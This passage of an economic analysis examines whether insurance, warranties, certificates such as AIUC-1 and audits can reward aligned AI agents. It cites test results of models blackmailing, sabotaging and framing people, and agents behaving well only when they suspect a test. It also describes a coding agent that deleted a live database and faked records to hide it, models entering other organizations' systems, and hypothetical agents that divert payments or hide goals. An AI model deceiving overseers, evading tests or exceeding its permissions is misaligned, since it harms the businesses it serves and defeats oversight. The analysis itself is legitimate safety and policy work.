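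Researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases across three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted temptation in dilemmas much like those in the tests only reduced the rate to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

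However, training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

Training worked better with examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice, so the AI itself faced no temptation. These examples were as effective on the original tests as the largest set of lookalike dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best in the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. A model trained on the answers before this rewriting still misbehaved in 19% of cases.

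Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from such documents survived further training. So training can improve an AI's conduct in situations that nobody has listed, and the argument for the market depends on this.

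Customers can't easily reward a developer for teaching a model the reasons for good behavior. Suppose they complain about a fault and the developer eliminates 95% of cases, either by teaching those reasons or by training the model on examples similar to the ones customers reported. The complaints stop either way, and the difference appears only in situations that customers haven't encountered yet.

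Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling its tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those dilemmas. A customer who compared only their blackmail rates would have had little reason to prefer either model.

The results do give the optimists one good argument. The broader method needed far less training text, so a developer that only wanted to end complaints cheaply might choose it and improve its model's alignment as a side effect. It is unclear how often this happens. Kutasov and colleagues found their best method by trying many sets of examples and checking the results in separate audits, and a developer that stopped once its customers were happy might never have found it.

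In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model was drifting away from the character that Anthropic had trained. This matters to firms that buy through a software company, which may give an invoice agent built on Claude a different name. The effect may not carry over from a fictional scenario to a real accounts department, or from Sonnet 4 to current models, but a developer's safety results don't necessarily apply to the product that the wholesaler buys.

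### How many of the 500 invoices counted?

All these results come from tests, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report.

This could shrink the useful sample in a buyer's trial. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one with 480 of the wholesaler's 500 old invoices. Only the other 20 invoices then show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. By the rule of three, a clean trial rules out only misbehavior rates above 15% in real work, rather than all rates above 0.6%. An agent that would divert 1% of the payments it believed to be real would have an 82% chance of passing.

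The figure of 480 is made up, and a pile of old invoices might arouse much less suspicion. An agent can also consider that something might be a test without behaving differently because of it. Some agents might suspect a test during real work and behave well then too.

The wholesaler can also make its trial harder to recognize. Last year's invoices have last year's dates, and the suppliers never reply to emails about them. If the agent worked on today's invoices while the bank held every payment for a day, it would have fewer clues that it was being tested. This wouldn't help against an agent that was waiting for more authority, because the agent could tell from its permissions that it didn't have that authority yet.

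### Faults that cost the buyer nothing

Fixing known failures doesn't stop others from appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of misbehavior in leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers.

Customers' responses to an agent's behavior would depend on whom it harmed. A firm that discovered sabotage in its code would complain at once. If an agent helped the firm cheat its suppliers, the suppliers would complain, but the firm might still renew its contract for the agent. An employer would probably object to an agent that coached whistleblowers, even if the public benefited from what they revealed. Customer pressure improves an agent's behavior toward the customer, which can make its behavior toward other people worse.

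Misalignment is most likely to disappear when it damages work the customer is paying for and can be traced to the agent. Gamed tests and false reports of finished work fit this description, as do edited purchase orders if the firm checks its accounts. Developers can measure these faults, customers will pay to remove them, and the results from 2025 suggest that ordinary product development can reduce them a lot within months.

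Commercial pressure is much less likely to eliminate misbehavior that doesn't affect the quality of the work. An agent that breaks a rule, gets the right answer and hides what it did looks reliable unless somebody reads its reasoning. In the two-by-two table, it counts as reliable but misaligned, as do the agents that copy bank details or wait for wider payment rights, and making any of these agents more reliable would not make them aligned.

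More reliability could make AI agents more dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies might use good reliability scores to justify deploying agents too early. For example, a wholesaler might have a clerk check its agent's price quotes while 88% of them are right, but let the agent work alone once 93% are. Dropping the clerk is sensible if the training that improved the agent's quotes also made it better aligned. But if the agent only became more competent, the wholesaler has removed the person most likely to notice it misbehaving in other ways.

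## Can insurance and warranties make safety pay?

A wholesaler that stops checking its agent's work takes on a risk it can't measure well. It could pay an insurer to carry that risk. The insurer would lose money whenever it misjudged an agent, so it would have a reason to find out which agents are safe. It could then charge lower premiums for those agents, and even a wholesaler that knew nothing about alignment would see the difference in price.

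### A premium for the invoice agent

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the agent causes a $1 million loss, perhaps by sending a large batch of payments to the wrong accounts. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. An insurer would charge that plus something for its costs and profit. Spread over 40,000 invoices, $20,000 comes to 50 cents an invoice, out of the $4 that the agent saves.

The insurer might then suggest a safeguard, such as having the bank hold payments to new accounts for a day. If this halves the chance of a loss, the expected loss falls to $10,000, so the safeguard is worth up to $10,000 a year. If it costs $3,000, the wholesaler should accept. An agent with an equally good safeguard built in would cost 25 cents less per invoice to insure than its rivals, so its seller could charge more for it.

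An uninsured wholesaler would have the same reason to want the safeguard, since it would bear the loss itself. The insurer mostly adds knowledge. On its own, the wholesaler would expect one such loss in 50 years and would never learn whether the delay helped. An insurer with 2,000 similar clients, half of whom use the delay, would expect about 20 claims a year from the clients without it and 10 from the clients with it. Two years of claims would usually be enough to show that the delay works, and the insurer could then require it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurers can make safety standards a condition of cover, charge safer clients less, audit or monitor clients, and refuse claims from those who broke the terms.

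Real discounts may be too small to persuade insured businesses to buy worthwhile safeguards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security. On a $20,000 premium that is $5,000, half of what the delay is worth. With that discount, an insured wholesaler would turn down a $7,000 safeguard that prevents $10,000 of losses, while an uninsured one would buy it. Insurance makes people less careful unless its price or conditions reward care, a problem economists call moral hazard.

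### The insurers' own case

Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang make the broadest case for this approach in their 2025 essay *Underwriting Superintelligence*. They founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for AI agents, so they would profit if they are right. They also know AI developers well. Fortune reports that Kvist was an early Anthropic employee and that Dattani ran operations at METR, which tests frontier models.

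The essay argues that developers' voluntary promises are too weak and that government rules come too slowly. Insurers pay when something goes wrong, so they want standards that prevent losses. But they also want customers, so they have a reason to avoid standards that make AI too troublesome to use. Auditors check whether firms meet the standards, and insurance claims show which requirements worked. Insurers then revise the standards and their prices, and the essay calls this repeating cycle an "incentive flywheel".

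*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, draws on the example of Benjamin Franklin, who helped to found a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752. The paper credits fire insurance with rewarding safer building practices and punishing reckless ones.

Insurance is a serious answer to the buyer's problem because an insurer that misjudges an agent loses its own money. The wholesaler can't judge an agent's motives, and a salesperson or a paid auditor loses little by being wrong about them. But the argument assumes that the insurer can tell safe agents from dangerous ones and would have to pay for the losses that matter most. The policies now on sale make both assumptions look weaker.

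### What the policies cover

AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The first policy to take effect under its AIUC-1 standard covers voice agents made by the speech company ElevenLabs. The agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs' announcement lists made-up answers, unauthorized actions and leaked data among the risks. The announcement doesn't give the premium or the exclusions, so other developers can't use it to work out how much money a safer agent would save.

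Armilla, a Canadian firm, sells policies on behalf of underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. In January it raised its coverage limit to $25 million per organization (Armilla, 2026). The policies have a broad trigger, which Armilla describes as the AI's failure to perform as intended, leading to damages. The current policy covers claims over an agent's incorrect decisions, improper use of tools and failures to pass a case to a person.

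The third and oldest product is aiSure, which Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold since 2018, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The insurer and the client agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the AI does worse.

| Product | What triggers payment | Highest limit found | A gap that matters to the wholesaler |
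|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Not stated in ElevenLabs' announcement | $50 million | The agent's seller may hold the policy |
| Armilla | The AI fails to perform as intended and causes damage | $25 million | Mostly covers claims by other people |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Performance falls below an agreed target | Not reported by CSIS | Pays only for what the target measures |

Armilla's policy has an easily missed gap because it covers claims made by others. It should pay if the agent leaks a supplier's bank details and the supplier sues, but if the agent sends $20,000 of the wholesaler's own money to a fraudster, nobody else has a claim. CSIS notes that such losses need a separate crime policy, which most businesses don't carry. Even a wholesaler that has one should ask whether an AI's output counts as an "instruction" under it, as the insurer Chubb tells buyers to do. Lawyers quoted by GARP,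 an association of risk managers, warn that many policies don't cover fraudulent transfers at all.

None of these policies appears to price misalignment specifically. The closest is a policy from Chaucer, one of Armilla's underwriters, which covers "deviations from expected AI behaviour" along with made-up answers and declining accuracy. Such a policy might well pay for damage done by a scheming agent, since the victim wouldn't have to prove what the agent was trying to do. But the insurer must set the premium beforehand, so it needs to know how likely the damage is.

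Trout and colleagues do discuss misalignment. Their report, whose lead author works for AIUC, includes reward hacking and scheming in a list of common failures. Their example is a coding agent from the company Replit that had orders to freeze all changes. It deleted a live database and faked about 4,000 records to cover this up. They suggest a formula for the premium:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

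Exposure is how much the client uses the agent, and accumulation is an extra charge for the risk of many claims at once. The probability would come partly from tests of how often the agent fails under expected conditions. A scheming agent would pass those tests for the same reason it passed the wholesaler's trial, so its premium would be low.

Insurers could also base prices on records of what an agent does at work, as *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes. This should help with the agent that edits purchase orders, because the edits would be in the record. It helps less with an agent whose record is clean so far.

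Trout and colleagues also advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including "systemic defects". This is reasonable, since a defect in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. But a hidden goal that a model picked up in training would be such a defect. Under this advice, the insurer would cover a badly written instruction or a careless permission, which the wholesaler can check for itself, but would leave the wholesaler with the risk of a hidden goal, which it can't check.

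### Writing AI out

Specialist policies are still a small part of the market. Trout and colleagues say that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in ordinary policies whose wording doesn't mention AI, which the industry calls silent cover. A wholesaler with silent cover pays the same premium however safely its agent behaves.

Many insurers want to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that insurers across the US use. Its optional exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The definition covers any trained system that can create content, including text and code, so the invoice agent would count. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer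 W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that AI was used would be enough for it to refuse a claim.

Insurers have withdrawn less AI cover than their filings suggest. AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. The law firm Fenwick says some insurers are adding wording that confirms cover for AI, while others are removing that cover.

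CSIS thinks insurers' retreat is bad for both safety and adoption. It argues that when many firms can't insure an activity, it is effectively prohibited for them. Sales don't reflect this yet, since OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter of 2026. That may be because many buyers haven't read their policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risk, believes most companies don't know they have lost cover (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

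For safety, the picture is less gloomy than CSIS suggests, at least where the buyer itself would bear the loss:

| The wholesaler's cover | Who pays for the $1 million loss | What halving the risk saves the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The insurer | Nothing, unless its premium changes later |
| Excludes AI | The wholesaler | $10,000 a year in expected losses |
| Priced on the agent's safety | The insurer | Up to $10,000 a year in premiums |

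When an insurer replaces silent cover with an exclusion, the wholesaler has more reason to be careful. The wholesaler also loses the insurer's advice and can no longer spread the loss, so it may be unable to pay people harmed by its agent. But an exclusion doesn't reduce what a careful buyer gains from a safer agent.

### After the escapes

CSIS says that insurers have so far responded to the July 2026 incidents of misbehaving models with more exclusions, citing Verisk's confirmation that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. But Verisk confirmed this on July 10, 11 days before OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so that disclosure can't have prompted the drafting.

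Later reports fit the same trend. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the market was split over cover and had no clear standard. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies.

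Not everyone in the insurance industry supports broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has a commercial interest in opposing exclusions, because brokers earn their living by finding cover for clients, but his worry seems reasonable. A review written with input from about 700 security chiefs recommended that companies check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, a rogue agent's actions may not be covered.

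A blanket exclusion also gives careful developers no sales advantage, because their customers lose the same cover as the customers of reckless ones. Insurers would have to charge careful developers' customers less for cover to reward that care.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in using claims to learn about risk. Sellers (2026) notes in *OpenAI escaped and hacked just days ago* that two of the three organizations whose systems Anthropic's models entered did not know about it until Anthropic called them. A firm that doesn't know about a break-in won't make a claim, so the break-in won't appear in its insurer's records.

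### Promising a refund

A developer can promise to pay customers when its agent fails, without involving an insurer. Suppose a careful developer's agent fails at 1% of tasks and a careless rival's at 5%, and customers can't tell the two agents apart. If the careful developer promises $100 for each failure, the promise costs it an average of $1 a task. The same promise would cost its rival $5. If customers will pay $3 more a task for an agent with the promise, the careful developer gains $2 a task by making it, while the rival would lose $2 by copying it. Customers can then infer quality from the promise without testing the agents. Sanford Grossman and other economists worked out this theory of warranties around 1980.

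A warranty solves the lemons problem, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, but only for failures that appear before it expires. If an agent behaves perfectly until then, its seller pays nothing under the warranty, whatever the agent does afterward. The seller also has to know roughly how good its product is, because a developer that had unknowingly trained a scheming model would offer the warranty in good faith.

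The simplest warranty is to charge only for success. Intercom, a customer-service software company, launched its agent Fin at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer said so or left without asking for more help, so Intercom could also be paid when customers gave up in frustration. The waived fee is also tiny compared with what a bad answer can cost. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to pay a passenger C$812.

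Armilla offers developers a stronger guarantee, a performance warranty they can pass on to their customers. On Armilla's *AI Insurance* page, a co-founder of the software company Accend says that Accend needed an independent audit to bid for work from a large financial technology firm, and that Armilla, unlike other auditors, could also guarantee the performance of Accend's system. Armilla says that some customers' purchasing teams now specifically ask suppliers for AI cover. The company profits from such requests and chose its own examples, but they do show that some buyers want a guarantee backed by money.

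The main developers promise far less in their standard contracts. CSIS quotes OpenAI's business terms, which cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and says Anthropic and others have comparable terms. Such contracts typically include no performance warranty. If the wholesaler pays a developer $30,000 a year and loses $1 million, it can recover at most 3% of the loss. If it bought the agent through a software company, it may have no contract with the developer.

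In one large exception, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all agree to protect business customers from claims that a model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property. They don't extend this to harm from an agent's autonomous actions. The difference may be that the developer controls what the model is trained on, while the wholesaler decides which accounts the agent can reach. A developer that paid for every loss would also be paying for its customers' carelessness. So a low cap doesn't prove that a developer lacks confidence in its model. The caps are also too similar to help a buyer choose between developers.

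It might help if a developer made a narrower promise, such as paying $1 million if its agent gets around a permission that the customer had set up correctly. If the developer believed the yearly chance of this was one in 10,000, the promise would have an expected cost of about $100 per customer a year, compared with $10,000 if it believed the chance was one in 100. A developer with good evidence about its model's behavior could afford to make this promise, while one without such evidence would hesitate, so buyers could learn something about alignment from the promise that they can't learn from an error rate.

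### Boilers and break-ins

Supporters of AI insurance often appeal to history, and steam boilers are probably their best example. Boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. In 1865, an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people on the Mississippi, and the following year businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It spent heavily on inspectors, who looked for corrosion and tested safety valves. Owners who ignored the inspectors could lose their cover. Boilers became safer, although better steel, better designs and eventually state laws also contributed.

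Inspectors couldn't find every defect. In 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack hidden in an overlapping seam, where an inspector couldn't have seen it no matter how often he visited. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and the national engineering code of 1915 required a different kind of seam for large boilers.

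A hidden goal is more like that crack than a rusty valve. To deal with it, an insurer might have to demand changes in how developers train models, or better ways to look inside them. The wholesaler's insurer has no contract with the developer and little power to demand either.

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from computer attacks, is a closer match for AI, but its record is weaker. According to a CSIS summary, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurance largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped fund the attackers.

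Trout and colleagues are more positive. They note that the best quarter of cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average, and take this as a sign that good selection and safety advice work. Selection and advice may explain some of the gap, but if you rank 20 insurers by their results each year, the top five will beat the average even if the differences are pure luck. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which insured firms' losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. That is better evidence, though firms that buy insurance may also be the ones that take security seriously.

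Cyber insurers helped spread some basic precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers had agreed on minimum requirements, this could have happened much earlier and might have blunted the surge in ransom attacks in 2020 and 2021. A second login step is cheap, known to work and easy for an insurer to verify. Similar precautions exist for AI agents, such as narrow permissions, complete logs and delayed payments, and insurers may do a lot to spread them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to insist on these controls, which limit the damage from a misaligned agent but don't make it any less misaligned.

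### A thousand claims from one model

Insurance works best when losses are frequent, moderate in size and unrelated to one another. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients like the wholesaler, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects 20 claims a year. If the losses are independent, it will get more than 31 claims in only about one year in a hundred, so it needs a reserve of perhaps $31 million.

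Now suppose that all 1,000 clients use the same model, and that the 2% is the chance of a flaw that hits them all in the same year. The average loss is still $20 million a year, but it now comes from a 2% chance of losing $1 billion. The insurer must keep that $1 billion available. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting it at risk, each client's premium rises by about $100,000, on top of the $20,000 expected loss. The agent saves the wholesaler $160,000 a year, so a premium of about $120,000 would use up three quarters of the benefit.

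Three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says the insurance industry can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. This is why insurers want to exclude failures of the underlying model from their policies.

An insurer also learns less from its clients' records when they share a model. If 3,000 clients with independent risks each went a year without a disaster, the rule of three would suggest that the yearly risk is below 0.1%. But a flaw in a shared model would tend to hit many clients or none, so the insurer would learn little more about such flaws from all 3,000 than from one. The developer may also replace the model before the next year's results come in.

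Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well without much history. Early nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor runs. Trout and colleagues report that this was roughly right, while a government study from the same period had estimated one in 20,000. But engineers could study a reactor's design to work out how it might fail, and they can't yet do the same for a model's goals.

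An insurer of the developers themselves would have the best reason to try, since it would pay for flaws in the models and could ask to see how they were trained. But little such insurance is available. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for losses above $50 billion, and they look to governments to provide it instead.

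Coverage limits also affect which safeguards an insurer will reward. Suppose a safeguard removes a one in 10,000 yearly chance that an agent causes $5 billion of damage, preventing $500,000 of expected harm a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million would save only $5,000 a year in expected claims, so it would offer a smaller discount for this safeguard than for the one-day delay on payments.

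## Can certificates and audits show buyers what they cannot see?

An insurer or the wholesaler could price the risk of hidden goals more easily if somebody they trusted had already looked for them. Suppose a thorough search of one model costs $500,000. The wholesaler would never pay that on its own, but if 5,000 businesses use the model and split the cost, each pays $100. A certificate lets buyers share an inspection in this way, because one inspector examines the product and the buyers all rely on the result.

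This works only if the inspector can measure what buyers care about and has good reason to report it truthfully. Good products must also get the certificate more easily than bad ones. That may sound too obvious to mention, but Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found a well-known certificate that failed the test. He derived the condition from Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use in the form of odds:

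odds that a certified agent is sound = odds before × (share of sound agents certified ÷ share of schemers certified)

After 300 clean tests, the wholesaler had about six sound agents for every schemer. Leaving out the few unreliable ones, this is what three different certificates would do to those odds:

| Sound agents that get the certificate | Schemers that get it | Chance that a certified agent is scheming |
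|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | 14%, as before |
| 60% | 90% | 20% |

A certificate like the second could still help weed out unreliable agents. The third is worse than no certificate, and could arise if sellers of scheming agents were more eager to apply than other sellers.

### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1, the standard behind AIUC's insurance policies, is the best-known certificate written specifically for AI agents. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 controls in the January 2026 version. Most require policies, safeguards or records. Six require tests by outsiders, five of them at least every three months. The testers try to hijack the agent with hostile inputs and check whether it makes things up, gives harmful answers or strays from its job.

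The tool-call test is probably the most useful one for the wholesaler. It checks whether the agent takes unauthorized actions, reads restricted information or makes decisions beyond its scope. An agent that edits purchase orders could well fail if the tester gives it a chance to edit them.

Two provisions of the standard come close to testing a model's motives. The first lists deception as a type of harmful output, alongside angry responses and offensive content, so testers look for deceptive answers. A model that answers honestly until it has more to gain from lying would pass. The second calls for companies to keep "interpretability reports" on file for their major AI systems. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle reveal a hidden goal, but no control specifies what the reports must cover or find.

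A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model must also vet that model's developer. This vetting covers data handling, security and legal compliance, but the company doesn't have to ask whether anyone has checked the model for hidden goals.

If the 5,835 tests of ElevenLabs' voice agents were spread evenly, each risk category had about 417. By the rule of three, a clean result in one category would put its failure rate below about 0.7% under test conditions. That is better evidence than most buyers could gather themselves, but it has the same weakness as the wholesaler's own trial if the agent can tell it is being tested.

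Schellman, the first firm authorized to audit against the standard, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC helps the company find and fix gaps and tests the agent, then an auditor reviews the evidence. This usually takes four to eight weeks. Limebear's article for ElevenLabs, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, says that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified a voice agent in four weeks, and that its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. That speed is less alarming given that ElevenLabs' platform already met many of the requirements, but it still suggests that little of the work concerns the underlying model.

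The cybersecurity executive Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, worries more that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor. It also has a lot of freedom over what to submit, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them.

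AIUC would lose money on a bad agent it had insured, so it has a reason to test carefully for leaks and unauthorized payments, which lead to claims. It has much less reason to look for a misaligned goal that might produce no claims for years.

Something close to the wholesaler's invoice agent now has a certificate. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accounting software company BlackLine said in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1. A wholesaler considering such a product should follow Zeltser's advice and ask which agent, tools and model version the audit covered. It should also ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

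### The certificates that buyers already know

SOC 2, developed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), is the older model for this kind of assurance. An accounting firm examines whether a supplier has suitable controls for protecting data and running its systems. The more demanding version, Type II, also covers how the controls worked over a period, often a year. SOC 2 produces a report rather than a certificate, but buyers use it in much the same way. Even an excellent report does not guarantee that the supplier's AI agent will act correctly, for example by paying the right people.

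ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. An auditor checks whether the organization has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, written policies and followed them. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified. Because the certificate covers how the company manages risk and not how any model behaves, it did not rule out Anthropic's models later entering other organizations' systems.

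| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One AI agent in use | An organization's management of AI | A supplier's controls over data and systems |
| Who examines it | AIUC tests the agent, and an auditor accredited by AIUC reviews the evidence | An accredited certification body | An accounting firm |
| How often | Tests every quarter, audit every year | Yearly checks in a three-year cycle | Usually every year |
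| Who pays | The agent's seller | The organization | The supplier |
| A holder | BlackLine | Anthropic | ElevenLabs |
| What bears on motives | Tests for deceptive outputs, and interpretability reports on file | Only what the organization includes in its own risk assessment | Nothing |

All three examine conduct or paperwork, and the party being examined pays. Independent accreditation bodies oversee the firms that issue ISO 42001 certificates, a safeguard that AIUC-1 lacks. The schemes overlap, as BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows. BSI, a British standards company, certifies organizations under ISO 42001 and also audits operational controls for AIUC-1.

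AIUC-1 is quickly becoming easier for buyers to find. In July the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, let certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of suppliers, according to *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026). In October the AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC, which *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes as covering business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains to accountants how to use the certification when choosing AI tools.

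If purchasing departments start to require AIUC-1 as they now often require SOC 2, sellers will have a strong reason to pass its tests, but no extra reason to look for hidden goals in their AI unless the tests change to cover them. Buyers might also think the certificate proves more than it does, since "safe" is easy to misunderstand.

### The seal that bad websites wanted

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Microsoft and eBay used it. Edelman tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy by comparing lists of certified sites with data from a company called SiteAdvisor, for about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, gave each one a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer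 to check for spyware.

| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy | Share | Share among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses. One certified company made advertising software known to install itself without consent and to disguise itself as a printer driver when users tried to remove it.

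Edelman blamed weak checks. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own statements and on complaints from users. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything. A source Edelman cites found only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe also charged each site it certified up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from sites it turned away.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if the seal didn't help buyers tell good sites from bad. If good and bad applicants were equally likely to fail, rejecting 12% would leave the proportion of bad ones unchanged. And if bad sites were more likely to apply, certified sites could still be worse on average than uncertified ones.

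A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe had never promised to check. TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid adware or large amounts of email. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. An AIUC-1 mark could mislead buyers in the same way if they took it as evidence about an agent's goals.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal, checked its applicants more thoroughly and seems to have done better, although with only three bad sites the difference could be chance. But it was a less successful business than the laxer seal. It issued few certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later closed its privacy program to new ones.

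Edelman suggests that buyers may keep trusting a worthless seal, and sellers keep paying for it, because some users learn slowly. Worse sites could then exploit the reputation that the seal gained from an early group of good sites. TRUSTe's record fits this explanation. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. But Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behavior, so some of them may have changed in the meantime.

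An important difference with AIUC-1 is that AIUC tests agents instead of taking sellers at their word. Good agents should pass more easily where the tests cover the relevant failures. The best one can expect at present is that hidden goals make no difference to whether an agent passes, and TRUSTe's history is a reason to watch who applies.

### Auditors whom nobody could choose

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment on whether auditors become more honest when their incentives change. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly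 40,000, so some auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

The study covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
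- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory complying with a pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less common. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring auditors who were more honest.

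The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut back. Duflo and colleagues think these factories cut back because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and would now find out about them. Before the experiment, the regulator had cut off power or water to about 10% of the factories within a year. An honest report on an AI agent would have less effect if customers read it and renewed their contracts anyway.

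Because all four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for instance, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would attract business even with some checks.

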